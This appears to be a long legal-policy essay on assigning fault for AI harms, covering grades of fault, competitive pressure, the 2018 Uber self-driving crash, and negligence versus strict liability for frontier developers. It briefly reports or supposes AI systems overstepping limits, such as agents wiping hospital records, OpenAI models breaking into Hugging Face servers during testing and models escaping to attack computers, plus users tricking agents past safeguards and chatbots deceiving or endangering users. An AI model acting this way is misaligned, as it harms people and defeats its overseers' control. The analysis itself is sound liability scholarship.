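*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, observes that one can classify risks by the intentions of both the system's builder and its users. The table below replaces the builder's intention with the builder's grade of fault. In every case, a company sells an AI agent that can operate computers, and a hospital loses its patient records.

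| Developer's grade of fault | The agent served a malicious user | The agent acted as nobody wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The company builds a special version for an extortion gang and takes a share of the ransom | Impossible, because the company wanted the harm |
| Knowledge | Logs show a gang using the agent to wipe one hospital's records after another, and the company keeps the account open for the fees | Engineers know that an update will wipe the records of any hospital with a certain old database, and send it out anyway |
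| Recklessness | Testers find an easy trick that gets the agent to attack hospitals, and managers release it on schedule without a fix | Testers find that the agent often deletes records to free disk space, and managers release it on schedule without a fix |
| Negligence | Nobody tests whether the agent would help an attacker, although every competitor runs such tests | Nobody tests what the agent does when a disk is full, although every competitor runs such tests |
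| None | The company tests thoroughly and fixes what it finds, but a spy agency gets past the safeguards by a method new to everyone | The company tests thoroughly and fixes what it finds, but the agent has a fault that no known test would have revealed |

The company in the top row may care only about the money, but Ashton notes that this is no defence, because the law treats a means to an end as directly intended. The attack is the company's means of getting the ransom, whereas the passengers' deaths in the insurance bombing were a side effect.

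The managers who ignored their testers behaved identically in both columns. Someone who sorts only by what the system did would file one case under misuse and the other under accident, and might never ask about the managers in the first case because the person who misused the system is more obviously to blame. This could easily happen with the Florida State University shooting. Meyer (2026) reports in *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* that the gunman exchanged messages with ChatGPT until minutes before he killed two people. He misused it regardless of what OpenAI had done beforehand, so calling the case misuse leaves open whether the company was careful, negligent or reckless.

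Developers can hardly claim that they didn't foresee misuse. Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (2026) discusses obscene deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok and notes that users can easily trick AI systems into producing prohibited outputs. It also quotes OpenAI researchers who admitted in 2024 that nobody can reason about the safety of these systems the way engineers reason about the safety of cars. A developer who knows this is aware of a risk, which is one requirement for recklessness. Whether the risk is substantial and unjustifiable is a separate question, and the answer might differ between a tool that writes poems and one that alters photographs to undress people.

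The law has long held accessories responsible for other people's crimes, but this rule covers at most the top two cases in the misuse column. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* explains that English courts can convict an accessory as if he had committed the crime himself. But the accessory must have intended to assist or encourage the crime, and managers who merely ignored a test report had no such intention. To hold them responsible for the gang's attack, a court would need another rule, such as civil negligence or an offence that requires only recklessness.

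The table would need a third column for products that work as planned and do harm as a by-product. The companion apps in the Harvard audit served no malicious user, and they seem to have done what their designers wanted, which was to keep people talking. The anger was the only unwelcome result. X-corp's system is a similar case. The grades of fault would apply to these products without change.

### Whether engineers would recognise themselves

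In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Evan Murphy suggested replacing "accident" with "gross negligence" or "recklessness" for catastrophes from misaligned AI. Bensinger predicted that this would backfire. He expected that a machine-learning researcher who hears about "recklessness risk" may notice that he doesn't feel reckless at work and conclude that he isn't responsible. Other people, he predicted, will look for negligent-feeling thoughts in themselves, find none, and decide that the risk is low. Bensinger thought the main trouble with "accident" was that it sounds minor, since people use it for breaking a plate. Murphy called this a fair point and suggested "catastrophic accident risk" instead.

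One reply is that Bensinger's researcher has misunderstood the terms. A negligent person typically doesn't realize that anything is wrong, and a reckless one may not think of himself as reckless. The managers in the table may believe they are making a responsible commercial decision. As Ashton says, an external standard determines how much risk is too much, so that belief doesn't clear them.

But Bensinger was predicting how people would react, and people do misunderstand things, though nobody in the thread had evidence either way. If Krueger read the Uber engineers correctly, their example supports Bensinger, since anyone who can persuade himself that a missing brake makes little difference can surely persuade himself that he isn't reckless. It would be sensible to keep grades of fault out of the names of technical problems, because an engineer can learn what to fix from "the agent deletes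 records when the disk is full" but not from "the managers were reckless".

Bensinger's other worry, that people would argue about psychology when they should be looking at the AI, has a better answer, because a rule based on fault can concentrate on what the company did. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* grades companies by their checking procedures. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) proposes a crime for which prosecutors would have to prove that the company developed and deployed an AI system that caused serious harm. The company would then escape conviction only by proving that it took reasonable precautions. He expects a prosecution to become "a trial of the safeguards", in which the lawyers would presumably spend their time on test results and monitoring, where Bensinger would want their attention. This works because Slabe's offence is essentially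 negligence, whereas proving recklessness still requires showing what the managers knew.

### Whether negligence is a political judgement

Dagon wrote that the distinction between accidental and negligent is "always a bit political". Calling a harm negligent implies that it would not have happened if somebody had behaved better, and Dagon thought it pretty much impossible to assign blame based on worlds that never existed. Dagon added that listeners would recognise a new word as an attempt to shift responsibility, by describing the risk as something particular people are bringing on everyone else rather than something that might happen. Krueger didn't answer this directly, but he would probably accept the last point, since he did want to shift responsibility.

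Courts routinely answer narrow questions about hypothetical worlds, such as whether the company would have found the fault if it had tested the agent on a full disk. An expert can run that test, and a civil court doesn't need certainty. Politics has more influence on what counts as "reasonable" or "unjustifiable", because somebody must decide how much convenience or profit is worth a given risk to a stranger. But people have to make the same decision about cars and medicines. The word "accident" isn't neutral either, if Krueger is even partly right about how listeners hear it.

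A judgement of fault also doesn't depend only on someone's view of AI risk. Krueger worries about human extinction. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, dismisses much of the talk about extinction, yet calls the OpenAI experiments behind the Hugging Face attacks of summer 2026 reckless. This is limited evidence, since both men criticise the AI companies.

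Dagon's objection is harder to answer for a disaster that hasn't happened. Nobody will hold a trial after human extinction, so anyone grading a developer's fault must do it in advance. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a 2026 post from Krueger's newsletter The Real AI, considers whether existing laws against recklessly endangering people would be enough. These laws clearly cover firing guns into the air or building a bridge from poor materials, and the post argues that AI companies are likewise doing a shoddy job on a safety-critical system. It concedes that the bar seems quite high in the United States, where the law focuses more on stopping people from repeating roughly what has already killed someone than on speculation about what might. It suggests pointing to deaths that chatbots have already contributed to, and says such a case could succeed if people widely knew and acknowledged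 the facts about AI risk. Dagon was right to the extent that getting people to acknowledge those facts is a political task.

Dagon also allowed for disasters that result from many actions by many people, none of whom is careless enough to count as negligent. Grading each release by fault would not help with these, because every developer would get the lowest grade of fault.

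## The case that competition and incentives explain the harm better

Writers on structural risk start from disasters like the ones Dagon described. They hold that capable, well-meaning people can still cause a catastrophe if they gain by being fast and lose by being careful. If that is right, people who look for a malicious or reckless culprit will often miss the cause.

### How careful people end up in a race

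Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that talk of misuse and accident concentrates on the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the system or the system that failed. Such talk also assumes that the danger would have been much smaller if that person or system had behaved differently. They assume instead that in many situations the risk would have stayed about the same. They suggest that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off. Their historical example is the First World War. On one prominent account, which historians still debate, the interlocking timetables of Europe's railways forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On this account, the railways helped turn defensive decisions into a war even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

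This could happen to AI developers. Suppose two companies are about to release competing AI agents, and each can either spend three months on testing or rush. The table gives one company's profit, using invented numbers.

| | The competitor tests | The competitor rushes |
|---|---|---|
| The company tests | $100 million | $40 million |
| The company rushes | $150 million | $80 million |

The company earns more by rushing, whatever its competitor does. The same is true of the competitor, so both rush and sell the public untested agents. Each makes $80 million, when it could have made $100 million if neither had rushed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The people running these companies need not be stupid or especially greedy. Replacing one of them with someone who refused to rush would achieve little, because that person's company would lose $40 million and the other company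 would still sell its untested agent.

Liability can still change these incentives. If rushing has a 5% chance of causing $1.5 billion in harm, and courts reliably make the company pay for it, rushing costs an extra $75 million on average. The company then earns more by testing, whatever its competitor does. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves list legal liability and regulation among the ways a country can change structural pressures. They think the problem is harder between countries, because no authority governs them all.

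The structural view and the fault view can agree on a good deal of policy. In a comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Whittlestone's co-author wrote that when things go wrong, the reason is often a complicated mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives. If so, showing that incentives contributed to a harm doesn't rule out that someone was also at fault.

### What happened in Tempe

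Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main AI example is the Uber crash. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. (*Clarifications* mistakenly says that a passenger died.) Relying on press reports, Zwetsloot and Dafoe, like *Clarifications*, attributed the disabled brake to the fear of looking bad next to competitors. They added that the engineers felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

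Nine months after their article, the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report gives a different account of the brakes. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency brake, which Uber disabled whenever its self-driving system was on. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Uber's system could also brake hard, but its engineers had made it wait one second first, in case of a false alarm. If a crash was unavoidable by then, it would only sound an alarm and slow the car gently.

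The worry about false alarms partly fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account. But the NTSB did not report that anybody wanted to outdo a competitor or please the boss. That motive may be real, though the evidence for it is weaker than it should be for the leading example of a structural failure.

The engineers had built software that did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of where she had been each time the classification changed. It detected an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, waited one second, and sounded the alarm with 0.2 seconds left. Uber's trainers were teaching its drivers to watch for jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators they routinely encountered them. The company therefore knew about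 the danger, whether or not the programmers did.

In the autumn of 2017, Uber's managers cut the crew of each self-driving test car from two people to one. This let them put more cars on the road, and they thought a new tablet had made the second person's note-taking easy enough for the driver to do. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. They still caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and fired nine. The self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience in safety.

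The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, knew the rule about phones and had completed the same route 73 times. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her lawyers said she was reading work messages on another phone. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

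The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they asked a neighbouring county to decide whether to charge the company. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), replied that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber as a corporation, and gave no reasons. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment under a plea agreement and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). *13-1201. Endangerment; classification* (Arizona Revised Statutes, 2023) defines endangerment as recklessly putting another person at substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Vasquez therefore admitted to recklessness, a higher grade of fault than the negligence prosecutors had first alleged, but the offence doesn't require a death.

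The safety driver's lawyer told the judge that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out alone. No civil court decided whether it should, because Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash (Fortune, 2018).

### The same crash described in three ways

An engineer who regards the crash as an accident will ask what failed and repair it, as Uber's engineers did. They made the software keep track of an object after reclassifying it, made it account for jaywalking, and removed the one-second delay. They also moved their own radars to another frequency so that Volvo's automatic braking system could stay enabled. Volvo ran 20 simulations with small variations in how Herzberg might have walked, and its braking system prevented the collision in 17. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 miles per hour.

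The NTSB's cover calls the document a "Highway Accident Report", but the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, attached a statement that the crash "was not an accident". He reasoned that accidents are unforeseeable, whereas this crash was predictable except for its exact time and place. Byrnes would accept calling the crash an accident, but Krueger would agree with Landsberg.

A structural analyst will ask why the company had so few safeguards and who could have given it a reason to have more. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, drew on 48 reports and documents about the crash and notes that Uber had chosen Arizona partly for its light regulation, after California revoked the company's licences for flouting the rules there. If states compete for test fleets by regulating lightly, they are in a race too. The remedy is a rule that applies to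 everyone. The NTSB recommended that federal regulators require companies to submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary, and that Arizona approve a company's safety plan before letting it test.

Grading fault depends on what each person was aware of and how far each fell short. Vasquez's plea settles her grade as recklessness, but there is no ruling on the managers. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in claims for damages. The facts it reported would support a finding of ordinary civil negligence, since the managers removed one safeguard and hardly used another. Recklessness is less clear. The investigators concluded that Uber "did not adequately recognize" how readily people stop watching a machine that usually works, which points to negligence. But managers who were firing drivers for using their phones plainly knew that some drivers did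 so. A prosecutor could have argued that the managers disregarded this when they left the drivers alone and seldom checked on them, and the defence would have pointed to the firings as proof that they hadn't.

The managers may have shown what continental European law calls "conscious negligence". *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (Giannini and Kwik, 2023) describes this as the state of mind of a person who sees that harm is possible but unreasonably refuses to take the possibility seriously. Whatever their state of mind is called, this approach would make the people at fault pay or face punishment, so that future managers think harder before removing a safeguard.

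The structural account explains this case less well than its proponents suggest. It assumes that changing one agent's behaviour would often leave the risk much the same, but an attentive driver or a working Volvo brake would probably have saved Herzberg. Competition also did not force Uber to send drivers out alone. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, used two people in each car.

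The explanation from competition and incentives does better with the Vasquez case. According to research the NTSB reviewed, people are very poor at watching for failures in an automated system, and they get worse as the failures become rarer. Uber had already caught 18 other drivers with their phones, so a different driver might well have looked away too. But the cause was how one company had designed the job, which it could have changed at any time. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that raised an alarm when the driver looked away for several seconds.

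### Whether pressure excuses a risky release

If competition did push a developer into a risky release, that pressure might justify the release, excuse it, or only explain it. An ambulance driver who runs a red light with a dying patient aboard is *justified*, because running it was the right thing to do. A driver who runs it with a gunman in the back seat is *excused*, because even if it was wrong, we can't fairly blame him. A pizza courier who runs it because his employer keeps only the fastest couriers is neither. The employer's policy explains what he did, and perhaps somebody should change it, but he is still at fault.

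Developers under competitive pressure mostly resemble the courier. The *Model Penal Code* allows a defence of duress only to someone who faces unlawful force or the threat of it, so losing customers doesn't qualify. In the table of profits, a company still makes $40 million if it is the only one that tests. A company could more plausibly claim it had no choice if it would otherwise go bankrupt, but the law doesn't generally let a business endanger strangers to survive. An engineer who would lose his job by objecting has a better claim to sympathy, but if we excuse him, the blame shifts to whoever put him in that position.

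A developer may say instead that it did what everyone else in the industry does. An American court rejected that defense in *The Tj Hooper* (Hand, 1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one of the barges behind each tug. A government station had broadcast a warning the evening before, but neither tug had a working radio. Only one company on the coast routinely fitted its tugs with radios, so the owner could fairly say that he had followed normal practice. Hand still found against him. Radios were cheap and reliable, and Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He held that some precautions are so imperative that a business must take them even if nobody else does.

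That last remark went further than the case required, because some tugs did have radios. For such cases Hand had a simpler rule, that if some in the trade have thought a device necessary, they were right and the others were "too slack". This rule would have been a problem for Uber, since Cruise kept two people in its cars. It would also be a problem for an AI developer that skipped a test one of its competitors runs. If no developer runs the test, the injured person must rely on Hand's broader remark and show that the test was available and worth its cost.

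Industry custom is probably more useful to a defendant in a criminal case. The Arizona Legislature's *13-105. Definitions* requires a gross deviation for recklessness, as the *Model Penal Code* does. A jury may hesitate to call something a gross deviation if every company in the industry does it, although the statute's standard is what a reasonable person would do, not what a typical person does.

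A related question is whether a developer can count the customers it would lose by waiting as part of the cost of a precaution. Suppose three months of testing would cost a company $100 million in profit and avert an expected $50 million of injuries. The company could apparently skip the testing under Hand's formula. But if $90 million of the lost profit would simply go to a competitor with an equally good product, society loses only $10 million by the delay, and the testing is well worth it. Courts rarely set out the sum this way, but it is hard to see why strangers should be injured so that one company rather than another makes the sale.

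The same reasoning helps interpret "unjustifiable" in the definitions of recklessness and criminal negligence. Uber could say that self-driving cars may one day save many lives, and that somebody has to test them on real roads. That may justify testing, but not with only one person in the car, because Uber could have had nearly all of the benefit with two. A developer that cites competition as a justification therefore has to show that taking more care would have left the public, and not just its shareholders, worse off.

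### "If we stop, someone less careful will lead"

In one well-known argument, a developer says that if it slows down, a less careful competitor will take the lead, so everyone is safer if it carries on. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's assumption about agents and avalanches supports only part of this argument. If the risk would be the same whoever led, the developer has shown only that someone else would have done the same thing, and a burglar can't defend himself by proving that another burglar would have broken in. The developer has to show that its own participation reduces the risk.

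Let *p* be the chance of a disaster if the careful developer leads, *r* the chance if the careless one leads, and *q* the chance that the careless one takes over if the careful one stops. If only the leader's system is dangerous, carrying on is safer than stopping only when *p* < *q* × *r*. If *p* is 2% and *r* is 3%, *q* must be more than two thirds. If *q* is only 50%, stopping cuts the risk from 2% to 1.5%.

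The argument fails if the competitor will release its system anyway and both systems are dangerous. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 4.9% if both companies go ahead, compared with 3% if the careful company stops. So the careful company needs some reason to think that its lead displaces or restrains the competitor. Its lead might, for example, set a safety standard that customers come to expect, but it might also make the competitor hurry.

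Even a developer that meets these conditions has justified only the risk it must take to stay ahead. If it is six months ahead and a known fault would take six weeks to fix, the argument doesn't justify skipping the fix. Each developer also judges for itself whether it meets the conditions, and has a large financial stake in the answer. If five developers all say that they are the careful one, at least four of them are wrong.

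Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary quoted by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, made a more disciplined version of this argument about autonomous weapons. He thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and the speed of their machines put American forces at a disadvantage. Work was waiting for evidence about the adversaries, whereas a developer that says "someone else will do it" is usually predicting what would happen if it stopped. The prediction may be correct, but no one can find out while the developer carries on.

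A voluntary pause is one way to test a developer's claim about *q*. If the developer stops and nobody overtakes it, *q* was lower than it claimed. If a competitor does overtake it, the developer was right about *q*, though perhaps not about how careless the competitor is. Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. It resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 miles per hour and with two people in the car. NHPR reports that the death forced other companies to slow down too, so Uber's pause did not lead them to speed up, at least in the short run. This is weak evidence about AI in general, because the death, rather than the pause, alarmed the industry. Competitors may be less cautious when a company pauses before anything has gone wrong.

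A pause also makes it harder for a developer to say later that it could not have stopped, and OpenAI's 2026 pause in training may be cited against it in this way. But if courts treated a pause as a confession that earlier releases were reckless, companies would avoid pausing. American evidence law has a compromise for a similar worry about repairs, and it would suit pauses too. An injured person generally can't use a repair made after the injury to prove negligence, but can use it to prove that the repair was feasible if the defendant denies it.

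### When nobody knows enough to be at fault

The structural view has a stronger case against blame if no single person knew enough or had enough control to be at fault. Writers on responsibility call this the problem of many hands. Giannini and Kwik list it among the reasons for what they call negligence failures, where it is hard to identify a person to hold liable using the usual tests of negligence, such as whether someone could have foreseen the harm. They also point out that an AI system's producer is not a single, uniform entity.

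Two teams at a company like Uber could together create a risk that neither knows about. Suppose a car has three safeguards: an automatic brake, a driver and a second person watching the road. Each fails independently in one dangerous encounter out of 100, so all three fail together in one out of a million. One team disables the brake, believing that two people are still watching, and expects the risk to rise to 1 in 10,000. Another team removes the second person, believing that the brake still works, and expects the same. With only the driver left, the risk is actually 1 in 100. Each team might have been able to defend the risk it thought it was taking.

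Vasquez, the driver, was the only person prosecuted for a crash to which, according to the NTSB, her employer's poor safety procedures had contributed. She admitted she was at fault, so she wasn't an innocent scapegoat, but as the last safeguard she was also easy to identify and visibly doing something wrong, which made it tempting to blame her. Giannini and Kwik warn against laws that simply require a human to supervise an AI system at all times. They argue that such laws clash with what we know about human attention, and they worry about scapegoating. Some legislators have tried to divide responsibility more carefully. Giannini and Kwik compare proposals and laws from Singapore, France and the United Kingdom, which include immunity for some users and specific offences for producers who mislead users about how a system works.

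Within one company, the problem of many hands is often a weaker excuse than it looks. If nobody knew that both safeguards were gone, that is because nobody was responsible for knowing, and someone decided how to divide the responsibilities. Uber made decisions of this kind when it operated without a safety division and chose an inexperienced safety manager. A civil court can find the company negligent for them without identifying any one employee who understood the whole danger.

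Civil courts can also hold several careless parties liable for the same loss. In *The Tj Hooper*, the barges leaked and their pumps failed, and sounder barges would probably have survived the gale. The court still held both the tugs' owner and the barges' owner liable to the people who had lost their coal. Criminal liability for recklessness is harder to establish, because a prosecutor normally has to find a person who was aware of the risk.

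The problem is much harder when several companies contribute to the harm. Suppose ten developers each sell a trading agent that is safe by itself, but the ten agents together can crash a market. No developer can test its agent against nine systems it can't access, and the developers have no common employer who should have ordered such a test. Unless they could reasonably have foreseen the problem and arranged a joint test, none of them is negligent. A regulator could require all ten to take part in a joint test. An injunction against a single developer, such as the one Florida has requested against OpenAI, would do little here, because the other nine agents would keep trading.

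## Ordinary negligence or strict liability for developers

If ten carefully built trading agents crash a market together, the people who lose money can't recover it through negligence law, because no developer was negligent. Under strict liability, a court could make a developer pay however careful it had been. Two law professors disagree about which rule should apply to the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale defends negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but wants courts to improve it. Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston prefers strict liability, and restated his case in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during testing.

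### What negligence law covers

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability to compensate people one has wrongfully injured) that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today. Under it, anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk of physical harm must normally take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan thinks this general duty suits AI models that can write software, discuss medicine and run errands online, since they can hurt people in many ways.

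He contrasts negligence with products liability, which covers only products sold or distributed commercially. A developer may be negligent even if nobody has sold its model. For example, an employee might steal a model's weights from a developer with poor security and use the model to kill people. A developer might publish its weights for free, with no commercial motive, and never test whether the model encourages teenagers to harm themselves. Or it might keep a model to itself and use it as a sales agent on message boards, where the model convinces a psychotic man that his delusions about his brother are true, and the man attacks his brother. In a precedent of sorts for the stolen weights, Florida's Supreme Court held in 2008 that whoever keeps anthrax must guard against others stealing it and using it to kill.

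This is a good argument against relying on products liability, but a weak one against Weil's proposal. His version of strict liability would apply to developing frontier AI, whether or not anyone sells it, so it would also cover the thief and the sales agent.

### The two gaps Ramakrishnan admits

Negligence law protects people from physical injury and property damage, but mostly not from purely financial loss or emotional distress. In a 1931 New York case, a lender lost money after relying on an audit report that accountants had carelessly prepared for a client. The lender couldn't recover because it had no special relationship with the accountants. By the same rule, someone who loses his savings to a fraudulent AI agent has no negligence claim against the developer, even if the developer never tested the agent for dishonesty. A child who suffers severe distress after a chatbot talks to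 him about sex has no claim either. Ramakrishnan calls this gap the "remedial black-hole problem".

Ramakrishnan would have courts borrow from the law on crimes and intentional wrongs. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things a person could not lawfully do, such as defrauding a customer or locking an innocent shopper in a store. His reasons include that many developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour, and that a developer makes the agent rather than merely hiring it. New York's highest court has allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee defrauded an outsider, on the ground that the bank knew or should have known that he might. Ramakrishnan opposes a general duty to avoid causing distress, because developers might then owe money to users who grieve when a company retires their favourite model.

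The second gap is that it is hard to prove a breach, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The developer holds the evidence, and outside experts may be reluctant to explain it to a jury. Many used to work for the big AI companies, and Ramakrishnan suspects they still own shares in those companies. Independent testers also need a company's permission to examine its models.

Ramakrishnan's answer is a *behavioural malfunction doctrine*. A plaintiff who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, could take the case to a jury without any other evidence of carelessness. Courts already do something similar under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that somebody in the warehouse was careless. In the milder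 version of his doctrine, the jury may infer that the developer was careless but doesn't have to. In the stronger version, the developer loses unless it proves that it took reasonable care.

He suggests several definitions of a malfunction. A court could ask whether the behaviour would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it, whether it violates a clear expectation of safety, or whether it goes against the developer's specific intentions. A plausible but mistaken diagnosis would probably not count, since competent doctors make those too. A good programming lesson that a thief later uses would probably not count either.

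### The comparison with wild animals

A plaintiff who sues for negligence has to establish what reasonable care in training, testing and containing a frontier model requires, and prove that the developer didn't take it. Weil doubts that this is practical when developers themselves can't verify whether a model is aligned. OpenAI had trained its models to follow rules that forbade such conduct and tested them in an isolated environment. These precautions failed, but Weil doesn't think they were obviously careless.

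American law imposes strict liability for activities that remain dangerous even when people are careful, including blasting, crop dusting and keeping wild animals. Weil thinks frontier AI development belongs in this category. Plaintiffs would then not have to prove what adequate precautions are, which experts in the field don't know.

Strict liability would also give developers a reason to take precautions that outsiders don't know about. Suppose an engineer knows of a fix that costs $1 million and would prevent $3 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the company saves money by adopting the fix. Under negligence, it may save money by doing nothing, because a plaintiff who doesn't know about the fix can't argue that the company should have used it.

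Ramakrishnan expects courts to resist the comparison. They have generally refused to impose strict liability on people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, because the danger lies in how buyers use them. The American Law Institute's current summary of the law also excludes any activity in common use, and building powerful models may become common. The point about sellers hardly applies to Weil's own example, since OpenAI hadn't sold the models and no customer had misused them. The tiger comparison is reasonable for a system that escapes and acts on its own but poor for misuse, because the danger from a tiger doesn't depend on how a customer uses it.

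Weil also supports bills in Rhode Island and New York that would make the developer pay when an AI system does something that would be wrongful if a human did it. The developer would not have to pay if a user, or an intermediary who modified the system, intended the conduct or was negligent. This test is close to one of Ramakrishnan's definitions of a malfunction. The two approaches differ most when the developer proves that it took every reasonable precaution. Under the malfunction doctrine, the developer is then not liable and the injured person bears the loss, but under the bills the developer still pays.

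Abraham and Sharkey take an intermediate position in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026). They would apply negligence to some AI harms, and products liability, strict liability or special legislation to others.

### Lost benefits

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model does while collecting only part of the benefit. He gives the example of a chatbot that answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Suppose a million answers prevent 20 deaths, but two people use the information to kill themselves. If the company earns $1 million from the answers and owes $10 million for each death, it loses $19 million under strict liability, so it will train the chatbot to refuse such questions. The refusals prevent two deaths but lead to 20 others. Under negligence, the company owes nothing if answering was reasonable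 and it took proper care, for instance by watching for signs that a user was suicidal.

Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) proposed that governments reward such benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change how the chatbot answers. That seems right, because if the company gets $50 million a year whatever its chatbot does, it still saves $19 million by refusing. The government would have to pay for particular kinds of useful answers, and Ramakrishnan doubts that it could run such a scheme.

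Weil's own analogy to wild animals offers a better answer. A keeper is strictly liable only for the danger that makes a wild animal unusual, such as a tiger biting a visitor, and not for a visitor tripping over the tiger's water bowl. If courts limited strict liability for AI in the same way, to dangers like an agent escaping and attacking other computers, it would not cover the dosage questions.

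Ramakrishnan considers a limit of this kind and finds it hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is plainly dangerous, but he asks whether the ability to find flaws in sophisticated or simple software would also count. He thinks a court could decide only by asking how much risk each ability creates and what justifies that risk, as it would in a negligence case. The ability to find flaws also helps the people who repair them. Once many models have this ability, publishing another may help defenders more than attackers, and strict liability would discourage developers from publishing it.

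### The amount of risky activity

Economists' standard argument for strict liability is that it gives people a reason to limit how often they do dangerous things, even when they do them carefully. Suppose a man drives to the shops by a long route because it is prettier, and so puts more pedestrians at risk. If he drives carefully, no jury will find him negligent for choosing that route. Under strict liability he would pay for any accident he caused, so he would take the long route only if the view was worth the extra risk.

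In another 2026 article, which Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil applied this to AI. He argued that a developer can't be liable in negligence for deciding to build a dangerous system if no reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong as a matter of law. An American court has held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to use. In an English case from 1951, the judge Lord Reid said that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour. He thinks a developer who tried this would risk punitive damages.

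He is persuasive about the decision to release a particular model. Weil's argument is stronger on how many times a developer does something risky. Suppose each run of a hacking test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape that costs outsiders $50 million, so each run imposes $50,000 of expected harm. If the tenth run is worth only $20,000 to the company, strict liability gives it a reason to stop at nine. A court applying negligence would look at how well the company contained the test, and probably wouldn't ask whether it needed a tenth run. But if the tenth run would also teach other developers something worth $100,000, canceling it would be a mistake. The better rule therefore depends partly on how much of the benefit goes to outsiders, which is very hard to estimate.

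### Harm that a company cannot pay for

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability works badly when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. In one of his examples, a company with $5 billion in assets can choose between three safety programmes for a model that might cause $200 billion of harm. The first three columns below give his figures, and the last two are calculated from them. The company's expected bill is the cost of the programme plus the chance of a disaster multiplied by the $5 billion it would lose.

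| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to others | Company's expected bill under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for the public, because it averts $1.8 billion more in expected harm than the basic one and costs only $190 million more. The company prefers the basic one because it can't lose more than $5 billion, however bad the disaster is.

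Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the company a reason to do better, since it might keep its assets by convincing a jury that it had been careful. His figures support this only in part. If the jury would accept only the comprehensive programme, the company will choose the basic one, as it would under strict liability, because it expects to pay $60 million with the basic programme and would have to spend $200 million to be safe from liability. If the jury would accept the advanced programme, the company will choose that, because $50 million is less than $60 million. A lenient jury therefore gets better results than a strict one from a company this small, even though the jury should require the comprehensive programme under Hand's formula, since spending another $150 million would avert $800 million of expected harm.

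A richer company has more to lose, so on the same figures it would choose the comprehensive programme under strict liability if it had more than $37.5 billion in assets, and under negligence with a demanding jury if it had more than $30 billion. Negligence therefore has a modest advantage here. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers can argue for safeguards more effectively within the company if the safeguards might win a lawsuit.

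The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, warns of failures too large for any insurer to cover. A developer probably couldn't pay for them either, so strict liability alone would deter developers least from the most dangerous failures.

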